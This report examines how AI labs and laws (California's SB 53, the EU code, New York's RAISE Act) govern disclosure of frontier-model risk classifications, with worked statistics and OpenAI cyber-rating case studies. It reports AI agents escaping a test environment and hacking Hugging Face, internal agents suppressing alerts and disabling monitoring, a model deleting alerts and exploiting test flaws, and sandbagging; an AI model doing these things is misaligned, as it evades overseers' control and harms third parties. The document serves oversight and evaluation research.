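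- how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision
- all test results that bear on the risks, with an explanation of how the testers ran and scored each test and drew out the model's abilities
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- available reports from outside evaluators, within the limits of confidentiality, or the reason for not using any

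This comes much closer to a full argument for a classification than anything in SB 53. Because the samples are random, a company can't send only the transcripts that support its case, and the AI Office can ask for more. The conditions under which the justification would fail are just as useful, because they commit the company in advance to what would count as evidence against its case. If one of those conditions occurs, or the model changes materially, the company must update the report. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a better model will replace the current one within a month.

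The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. A company can't remove commercial secrets, because the officials who read the report have a legal duty of confidentiality. It can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it has sent the office an interim version with the reasons for going ahead and the office thinks the company is acting in good faith.

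The public is entitled to much less. Signatories publish a summary "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary describes the results and safeguards at a high level, and a company may remove material that is commercially sensitive or would weaken the safeguards. Unlike SB 53, the publication clause does not require the company to mark or explain what it removed. A company does not have to publish a summary for a model that meets the code's criteria for being at least as safe as one already assessed.

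SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) says that the AI Office can enforce the rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones. The enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require a company to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

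The office can make good use of such detailed, unredacted reports only if its staff have time to question them. The experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter warned in 2025 that the office needed many more people, and supported a call to expand its AI safety unit to 100.

### Where New York differs

New York's RAISE Act was originally less like California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and on 27 March 2026 she signed the final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

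New York and California require nearly identical frameworks and transparency reports, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical. The redaction rules are the same, but the final text of New York's law, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires a lab to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework. California's law requires only a description of how the lab approaches each subject. A strict reading of New York's wording could force labs to replace some of the vague language in their frameworks.

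The other differences mostly concern the state's role. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. It needs the state's agreement on a timetable for reporting on internal use. The state may pass those summaries to other government bodies, which California's law does not expressly allow. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

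New York is also creating an office for the law within its Department of Financial Services. Large developers will pay for it and must file a statement of their ownership and contacts at least every two years. The department can make rules under the law. If its rules specified what a summary of a risk assessment must contain, they would fill the largest gap in both laws, and the labs would probably apply the same standard everywhere.

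### What the labs promise

The labs' own commitments are older than these laws and in some respects go further. OpenAI's 2025 framework commits the company to publish, for major releases, the scope of its testing, the evaluations in each tracked area and its reasons for releasing the model. SB 53 does not expressly require a lab to give its reasons. If a model is rated High or above, OpenAI also describes the safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of these disclosures.

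In version 2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to release key information about how it had evaluated and deployed its models, without sensitive details. This included summaries of its internal reports on capabilities and safeguards. The 2026 rewrite added the regular risk reports.

Google DeepMind promised less in its framework of February 2025. If a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aimed to inform the appropriate governments. How much it told them would depend on confidentiality, security and how sensitive the information was. The clause did not commit the company to informing the public, although Google does publish model cards.

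Terms such as "sensitive" are broader than the grounds for redaction in SB 53, so a lab can't rely on such terms when it redacts a document it publishes to comply with the law. It must also explain the redaction, even if its framework doesn't require this. The table compares the main rules and promises.

| Rule or promise | What the lab publishes | What only a government receives | What the lab may withhold |
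|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Its framework, and summaries of risk assessments, results and outside evaluators' involvement | Summaries of risk from internal use; reports of serious incidents | Trade secrets and information that would harm its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or whose release would break a law; it must explain redactions |
| EU code of practice | Summaries of its framework and model report, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | The full model report | From the public, commercially sensitive material and details that would weaken safeguards; from the AI Office, only what national security law requires |
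| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | The same as in California, with a more detailed framework | The same kinds of report, with faster notice of incidents | The same as in California |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Scope of testing, evaluations, reasons for release and, from High upwards, safeguards | No commitment in the disclosure clause | Details it considers necessary to protect, such as intellectual property |
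| Anthropic's policy | Key facts about evaluation and deployment (version 2); regular risk reports (since 2026) | A notice to the US government when a model needed more than basic protections (version 2) | Sensitive details (version 2) |
| Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework | No commitment in the disclosure clause | Information about a model that poses an unmitigated and material risk | Confidential, proprietary or otherwise sensitive information |

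### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first dispute under SB 53 began in February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model's cyberattack risk as High. According to Fortune (2026), the framework required safeguards for such models to keep them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before release.

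OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". The company had tried to clarify it in the system card released with the model. According to the card, the extra safeguards were needed only if High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. Based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, OpenAI maintained that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

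The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that the possible violation was "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

The outcome depends on whether the system card clarified the existing rule or changed it. If OpenAI had read the rule correctly and was also right about the model's autonomy, it complied. If the card added a condition, OpenAI had changed its framework and had to publish the revised version with a justification within 30 days. It would also have breached the earlier wording by releasing the model. The good-faith exemption does not clearly protect OpenAI, because it covers misleading statements, not failures to follow the framework.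 Still, a court might be reluctant to penalise a company for an interpretation that its framework's wording allowed.

The case also shows a weakness in using a lab's framework as the legal standard. Even under OpenAI's reading of its framework, the company complied only if the model lacked long-range autonomy, and OpenAI made that judgment itself. To contest it, the Attorney General would need the internal evidence behind it.

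The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. By December 2026, there was no public sign that it had acted on the complaint.

### Lawsuits under older laws

California did sue OpenAI, on 16 November 2026, but over a different matter. That July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. His office announced the subpoena in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) and added that it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws.

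The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under that law.

The limits of SB 53 may explain why the state turned to older laws. The act defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. That would be hard to prove after a hack that injured nobody. SB 53 also allows only fines. Under the older laws, California is asking the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give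 up profits, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

Much of the case is about what OpenAI told the public. The state alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments, yet for weeks missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also claims that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that the full extent of the problem was unknown because OpenAI had not answered the office's detailed questions (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

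OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem that every major lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident and was sharing information with the Attorney General. No court had ruled on the allegations when the case was filed, and they remain one side's account.

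Some of California's evidence against OpenAI comes from the company's own publications, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In October, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Company lawyers who worry that candid statements will end up in court can now cite this complaint. But the state's charge of deception rests on reassuring statements, so a lab that publishes its doubts early is less exposed to such a charge.

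Four advocacy groups brought a wider case in the same month. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. Private groups can't sue for the penalties in SB 53, so these groups also rely on the older Unfair Competition Law. They are asking the court to order the companies to change their behavior.

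## What evidence would let a reader check a classification?

A reader can check a classification if the report states which test results would have led to a different classification, and describes the tests well enough to show that they could have produced those results. It is much harder to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one, yet almost every report has to argue that a model falls short of some threshold, because a lab that rates a model High is also claiming that it is not Critical.

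### Ruling a danger in and ruling it out

To show that a model can do something, a lab needs only one good demonstration. If the model finds an unknown flaw in a well-protected program and builds a working attack on it, the lab has shown that the model can do this, however often it failed beforehand. The lab only has to check that the success was genuine, for example that the model had not memorised the answer or cheated.

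A failure proves much less. The model may lack the ability, but the testers may also have given it poor instructions or too little time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses the term "inability argument" for the claim that a system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The lab divides the claim into specific dangerous abilities and gives evidence that the model lacks each of them. The argument holds only if all of these statements are true:

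- The harm requires the ability that the test measures.
- A model with that ability would have passed the test.
- The testers drew out the best performance that an attacker could get.
- The model did not deliberately underperform.
- The score was so far below the danger line that chance is an unlikely explanation.

Easy tests are the most useful for ruling out a danger. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, gives the example of a multiple-choice test on solving laboratory problems, on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores lower is very unlikely to be able to guide someone through the real work. A higher score is only weak evidence of danger, because answering questions is easier than helping with laboratory work. Testers need hard, realistic tests to show that a model is dangerous, and these take longer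 and are more expensive. As models improve, they pass the easy tests long before labs have proof of danger, and labs can then no longer use their least expensive evidence of safety.

Deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", is the hardest of these problems to rule out. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which covers cyberattacks, considered models of that time very unlikely to be capable of it. It suggested extra training on the tested skill as a check, since a model would struggle to hide an ability throughout such training, but warned that the training may fail to bring out an ability the model has. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends comparing several elicitation methods and examining how scores change from one model to the next. Models have since become more likely to notice when they are being tested, so a report should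 say which of these checks the lab ran, which it can do without helping an attacker.

### Why "we cannot rule it out" can justify a higher rating

Labs sometimes have to choose safeguards when the evidence neither proves a danger nor rules it out. Anthropic faced this choice in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes the company's statement that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". ASL-3 was Anthropic's name for stricter protections meant for models that could substantially help people with a basic scientific education make weapons. Anthropic applied these protections as a precaution and stated that it had not determined whether the model required them.

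The reasoning depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, H the harm that the safeguards would prevent if it does, and C the cost of the safeguards. On average, the safeguards are worth having if

p × H > C

If a harm would be 100 times as bad as the burden of the safeguards against it, the safeguards are worthwhile whenever the harm's probability is above 1%. Nobody can estimate these quantities precisely, but this comparison shows why a lab can reasonably act on a danger it thinks is unlikely.

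A precautionary rating can lead to stricter filters, which may block legitimate biologists, and readers may take the rating as proof that the model is dangerous. A lab that has already accepted the higher rating also has less reason to pay for a decisive test. The report should therefore state whether the rating is a finding or a precaution, as Anthropic's did.

A developer that assigns a rating as a precaution still has to rule out the need for a higher one. When Anthropic adopted ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, it also ruled out the need for more advanced protections. A reader who accepts the precaution still has to check that claim, because a mistake there would matter more than a mistake about whether ASL-3 was needed.

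### A worked example

Suppose a lab tests a model on 20 tasks that represent steps in a cyberattack. It has decided in advance to rule out the danger if the model's true pass rate is below 20%. The model passes two tasks, or 10%, and the lab reports in the system card only that the result was "below threshold".

The 20 tasks are a sample of the many that an attacker might face, and the model might have passed more of a different 20. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true pass rates reasonably consistent with the result. With the exact (Clopper–Pearson) method, the upper limit is the pass rate at which a model would have only a 2.5% chance of passing two tasks or fewer, and the lower limit is the rate at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of passing two or more. For 2 out of 20, the interval runs from about 1% to 32%, which includes 20%, so the result doesn't rule out a true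 pass rate of 20%.

A direct calculation leads to the same conclusion. If the true pass rate were exactly 20%, the probability of two passes or fewer would be

0.8²⁰ + 20 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁹ + 190 × 0.2² × 0.8¹⁸ ≈ 0.21

A model exactly at the danger threshold would therefore score this low about one time in five. The next table shows what other results would have meant.

| Tasks passed | Score | Exact 95% interval | Does it rule out a pass rate of 20%? |
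|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 17% | Yes |
| 1 of 20 | 5% | 0.1% to 25% | No |
| 2 of 20 | 10% | 1% to 32% | No |
| 10 of 100 | 10% | 5% to 18% | Yes |

All four results are "below threshold", but only two support the lab's conclusion. The lab could have published the number of tasks and the number of passes without helping an attacker, and any reader could then have found the problem with a free online calculator.

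Even a one-sided 95% limit, which applies if a lab cares only about how high the pass rate could be, is about 28%. To support its rule-out, the lab would have to test the model on more tasks. Repeating the same 20 would not help much, because the sample of tasks would still be small.

The interval accounts only for chance, so a reader also needs to know how hard the testers tried to get the model to perform well. If better tools had let the model pass five tasks, its score would have been 25%, above the danger line, and no statistical analysis of the original result could have shown this.

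### The STREAM standard

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to tell labs what to report and to help readers notice what is missing. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Version 1 covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on chemical and biological weapons. The team expects STREAM to be fairly easy to extend to cyberattack and AI self-improvement.

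The standard has 28 items, some of which are alternatives, in six groups. The table lists the items in shortened form, with a judgement on whether a lab could publish each one safely.

| Group | What the report should state | Could a lab publish it without dangerous detail? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 items) | The ability tested and the threat it relates to | Yes, in general terms |
| | The scores that would rule the ability in or out | Yes |
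| | An example question and answer | Yes, with sensitive parts redacted |
| Test construction and marking (9 items) | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring | Yes |
| | How the testers made and checked the answer key | Yes, but not the key itself if it concerns weapons |
| | For human marking: who the markers were, how they worked and how far they agreed | Yes, without names |
| | For marking by an AI model: which model, how it marked and whether anyone checked its marks | Yes, with redactions in the marking instructions |
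| Elicitation (3 items) | The model version tested | Yes |
| | The safeguards that were active and any attempts to get around them | Yes, except for methods that still work |
| | The prompts, tools, extra training and computing limits | Mostly; some techniques may be dangerous or commercially valuable |
| Model performance (3 items) | Average or best scores; the margin of error and number of runs; results under other test conditions | Yes, unless a result points to a weakness that nobody has repaired |
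| Baselines (5 items) | For a human comparison: who took part, how they scored, and what time, tools and incentives they had | Yes, without names |
| | Without one: the reason, and another point of comparison | Yes |
| Interpretation (5 items) | The conclusion and the evidence behind it; the results that would have changed it | Yes |
| | A forecast of performance in the near future | Yes, though it may reveal commercial plans |
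| | The time available to consider the results; any notable disagreements | Yes |

A report earns one point for each item it meets fully and half a point for each it meets partly. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny if it falls short on any item that applies. The information must be in the report itself, so that readers don't have to gather it from several papers. A lab can leave out sensitive details without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and the report includes that body's statement about them.

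Large AI companies have also discussed among themselves how much to disclose. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, sorts information about biological tests into three tiers by who should see it. This suits STREAM well, because most items in the table are safe for the widest audience.

### How small omissions change the meaning of a score

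Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example of how the answer format can affect a result. OpenAI tested its models o1 and o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in laboratory work, and asked them to pick one correct answer. Both scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no more capable than its predecessor. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later used a harder format in which a model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier format had probably hidden the improvement. OpenAI stated the format in its report but did not explain how it could affect the result.

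A reader also needs to know which settings and which version of the model were tested. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) points out that changing a model's reasoning effort from "max" to "high" can affect its score, and that reports do not always include the setting. Labs also often test an early version and release another. If a model's safeguards made it refuse half the questions, a low score would be weak evidence of what it could do once someone had got around them. But in two of OpenAI's tests of o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the one without, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing both.

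A reader also needs human scores to compare with the model's. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, and it looked somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had faced a harder format on one test. If a lab compares each model only with the last one, steady progress towards a dangerous level can look unremarkable. But if the experts in a human baseline were rushed or poorly motivated, their scores will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is.

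Readers also need the results that count against the lab's conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) has a checklist of ways an inability argument can go wrong. One is circular reasoning, such as when a test's designers assume from the start that AI systems lack the ability being tested. Another is failing to look for evidence against the claim. Under STREAM, a report should therefore state what result would have led to a higher rating, and whether the lab recorded this with a credible outsider before testing.

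STREAM has no separate item for who made the final judgement. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), internal teams typically assess both a model's abilities and its safeguards, and outside assessors can confirm or supplement their work. The lab should report who designed, ran and interpreted each test, because a test has had less independent scrutiny if one team did all three alone. The lab can do this without naming individual employees.

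### Scoring three reports

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025, before STREAM existed. For each test, they counted the relevant items that the report met at least partly. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The highest share for any test was 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report and 5 of 19 in Google DeepMind's.

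The three reports had different strengths. For 16 of the 23 items, at least one report partly or fully met the item, so the labs could improve a great deal by copying one another. No report even partly met the other seven, which included an example question, full details of elicitation, and a statement of which results would have changed the conclusion.

Test questions can be misused or leak into training data, which is a reason to keep most of them private, but publishing one redacted example carries little risk. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons in its report but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the questions tested recall or the ability to plan.

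Labs' better argument against stating in advance which results would change a classification is that they judge the evidence as a whole, not by fixed scores. Reed and colleagues accept this and ask only for an indicative list of such results, which the lab may later reinterpret. That seems a fair compromise, because a lab that departs from its own list would have to give a reason.

All three scorers had helped to write STREAM, so this was not an independent test of the standard. They did send their assessments to the companies and consider any objections. They also noted that three reports may not represent the industry and that reporting seemed to be getting more detailed.

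Newer reporting schemes are broader. *EvalCards* (2025) covers general-purpose models and asks developers to give the benchmark, score and prompting set-up for each ability they test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) brings together published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, but it doesn't address whether a score is good enough for a safety threshold. That is the main question for a classification, and STREAM at least requires labs to give their own answer.

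A report could meet every item in STREAM, or in any other reporting standard, and still describe a test that has little to do with the threat, though an expert reader could then notice the mismatch. NTI similarly notes that good reporting can show that two evaluators used different methods but can't establish that both methods measure the same thing.

### A direct test with 153 novices

OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns how much a model helps people with only basic training. Benchmarks measure this only indirectly. The most direct safe test is to give a model to some novices, withhold it from others, and compare how well the two groups do on harmless laboratory work.

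*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, both groups worked on five tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

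The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. It also tended to get further through the steps of each task. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

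Only nine people in the trial succeeded, so it has the same weakness as the invented example and doesn't prove that the models were no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The pooled estimate makes an improvement of more than about 2.6 times unlikely. It is unclear whether a smaller improvement would count as "meaningful" help under OpenAI's threshold, because the threshold contains no number.

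The trial may have understated the danger because many participants used the models poorly, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis, and newer models may be more helpful. But the test was also easier than reality in some ways, since participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

Direct evidence of this kind is slow and expensive to collect. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, for a total of more than 22,000 hours. The last session was in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026, by which time Anthropic had moved from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6. An AI developer that waited for such a trial before every release would often be testing a model it was about to replace. Developers use benchmarks instead because they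 are much faster and cheaper, and can be repeated on each new version.

The trial also suggests that a high score on those benchmarks is weak evidence that a model would help a novice, though a low score can still support a rule-out. Leading models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, yet they made at most a modest difference to novices in a laboratory. Participants often got wrong answers from the models on the DNA task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

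Some researchers doubt that trials should aim for a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that a detailed account of how AI changes people's work is more useful than statistical power, partly because regulators do not currently need a single verdict. Such an account would help a lab design better safeguards, but it would be less useful for a classification, because the lab has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

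Hong and colleagues published their design, success rates and analysis code after an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security had assessed the risks and authorised publication. The board included one representative each from two of the trial's funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, which is the labs' own industry body. A lab that runs a similar trial internally could publish the same kinds of figures.

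## How do recent reports justify biological and cyber classifications?

In 2026 OpenAI raised its cyberattack rating twice, to High in February and to Critical in September, while its biology rating stayed at High. It justified the move to Critical mainly with attacks its model carried out in tests. It had to justify keeping the biology rating below Critical with what its models had failed to do, which is a weaker argument.

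### GPT-5.3-Codex: High in cyberattack as a precaution

In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cyberattack capability for the first time, without claiming that the model had reached the threshold. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) starts from past cyberattacks that caused severe harm, all of which OpenAI found had required three skills: finding advanced flaws that are useful in practice, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid discovery. OpenAI chose one test for each skill. Failing any test ruled out High, while passing all three was "necessary but not sufficient" for it. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High and applied the corresponding safeguards.

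The logic is sound if severe attacks require all three skills. OpenAI did not list the attacks it studied, though, so readers have to take this premise on trust. The text of the card also doesn't give the passing score for any of the tests.

The skill that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had lacked was consistency. OpenAI measured it with CVE-Bench, a public set of flaws in web applications, and ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because the rest had technical problems. The new model succeeded in 90% of attempts and the old one in 87%. With three attempts at each task, the difference is about three successes in 102, which could easily be chance. If CVE-Bench had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High, the gap between the two ratings was too small for the test to measure.

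The clearer gain was on Cyber Range, a set of 15 simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 and GPT-5.2-Codex solved eight. A scenario counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. For a model with probability p of success on each attempt, the probability of passing is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

A model that succeeds on one attempt in 20 would therefore pass a scenario 56% of the time. This rule makes sense for a test meant to exclude a danger, because it catches rare successes, but a pass is weak evidence that an attacker could rely on the model.

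OpenAI also checked whether the successes were genuine and found that in two scenarios the model had exploited mistakes in the test. In one of them, it deleted the alerts that its attack had set off. After OpenAI fixed the mistakes, the model solved one scenario as intended and failed the other. The card gives the result for every scenario, so readers can find an error in the text, where OpenAI credits GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with solving a scenario that, according to the table, only GPT-5.2-Codex had solved.

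Evidence from outside OpenAI was mixed. Irregular, a security company, found GPT-5.3-Codex better than GPT-5.2-Codex at simulated network attacks, with a success rate of 86% compared with 68%, but about equal on the other two groups of tasks. GPT-5.2-thinking, an older general-purpose model, matched or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in all three groups, although Irregular ran it with different software. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of longer attacks with several stages. OpenAI published these results but did not explain how much weight it gave them.

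This evidence supported classifying GPT-5.3-Codex as high risk for cybersecurity only as a precaution, and OpenAI's system card makes that clear. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). He called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as if OpenAI had established that the model reached that level.

OpenAI answered the Midas Project's complaint about this release by saying that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Yet in the cyber section of the card, OpenAI took the model's results as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". The model could have improved and still fallen short of the autonomy specified in the rule, but readers can't judge this without knowing how much was required.

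### GPT-5.6: why OpenAI stopped short of Critical

In July, OpenAI rated its newest models, the three GPT-5.6 models, High rather than Critical. Its main reason was that the two stronger models, Sol and Terra, could find flaws and build parts of attacks but could not complete an attack on a hardened target (one with strong protections) without human help. Both routes to Critical require success against hardened targets, so this failure rules out both, provided the testers drew out the best the models could do.

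OpenAI concluded that because the models were better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them, defenders had an opportunity to strengthen their systems first. It said this opportunity "may narrow" as models improved, which happened within two months.

In September, OpenAI published results for Sol as a comparison for its next model. Irregular found that Sol solved six of the ten CyScenarioBench challenges at least once, five months after GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none. In a separate test on real software and hardware, Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges. The models' ability to plan and carry out long attacks was growing quickly, so the rating increasingly depended on what counted as "hardened".

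### GPT-6 Astra: from a warning to a finding

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. The announcement contained no scores and did not identify the tests or the experts whose assessments had contributed, so outsiders could not check the claim. But the claim was modest, and waiting for a full report would have delayed the warning. OpenAI also used the announcement to pause internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, and it could hardly have explained the pause without disclosing its concern about the model's capability.

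The same post repeated that GPT-5.6 Sol was rated High, not Critical. By then, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI said Astra had not been involved, but did not discuss whether the attack changed its view of the models that were.

OpenAI presented its evidence on 1 September, when it declared the threshold met, and gave more detail in the system card two days later. The evidence consisted of standard tests, attacks supervised by OpenAI's own experts, and Irregular's results.

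#### The standard tests

Astra's most striking score, 100% on ExploitBench, was also the least useful. The benchmark tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, and Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated because Astra had probably seen some old flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then used a different published flaw from memory.

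OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reported that Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws in doing so. The results came from the version of Astra available to approved security specialists, not the one ordinary customers get.

According to Infobae's later report, *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), GPT-6 Astra gained full control in 31.5% of attempts on a test of recent flaws from the same months. This figure is not directly comparable with the 100% on ExploitBench, where a model gets full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds completely. A model with a 31.5% chance on every attempt would succeed at least once in five tries about 85% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the real chance varies from flaw to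 flaw, but it suggests that the scoring rule explains much of the gap and memorisation perhaps only a part.

Another internal test, Sandbox Bench, used 22 targets modelled on software that OpenAI runs. Astra broke into ten and Sol into one. OpenAI did not name the software because all but one of the flaws were still unknown to the public.

#### The attacks that settled the rating

The standard tests only partly cover the Critical threshold, which concerns unknown flaws in well-protected real systems. OpenAI's experts therefore gave Astra the source code of widely used software, a goal and a few common research tools. They supervised Astra for safety and checked its results but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the work. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants.

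Astra developed a working attack on a browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy they had supplied lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also attacked the core of an operating system, going from an ordinary user's rights to full control in less than 12 hours. These demonstrations are the strongest evidence in the card because the targets were real and the flaws were new, so Astra could not have memorised the answers.

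The two successes OpenAI described do not fully match the wording of the threshold, which calls for working attacks on "many" hardened critical systems "without human intervention". OpenAI wrote that the targets included a browser and an operating system, so there may have been others, and it did not say how Astra did against them. The card also does not give the number of failed runs. The experts' request to adapt the browser attack was a small intervention, though it contained only a new goal and no technical help.

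The two accounts also differ on one point. On 1 September OpenAI wrote that Astra had combined several flaws to take over the operating system. In the card two days later, it wrote that Astra had found several flaws but used one to complete the attack. Either result would be serious, but they are different achievements, and a reader can't tell which one Astra managed.

Irregular's tests mostly gave similar results. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with Sol's 34, and nine of ten in CyScenarioBench. It also found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. The important exception was that Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

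In July, OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 below Critical because the model had failed against hardened targets. In September, it rated Astra Critical even though Irregular had observed a similar failure. A good explanation is that one genuine success outweighs any number of failures, and OpenAI's experts had seen two. But "fully hardened" in Irregular's tests may mean something stricter than "hardened" in OpenAI's. The card defines neither term, though the difference between the two ratings depends on what "hardened" means.

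OpenAI probably judged correctly. If it was wrong, it was too cautious, and the result was a delayed release and tighter limits on legitimate security work. The same gaps would be much more worrying in an argument for a lower rating.

#### What OpenAI left out

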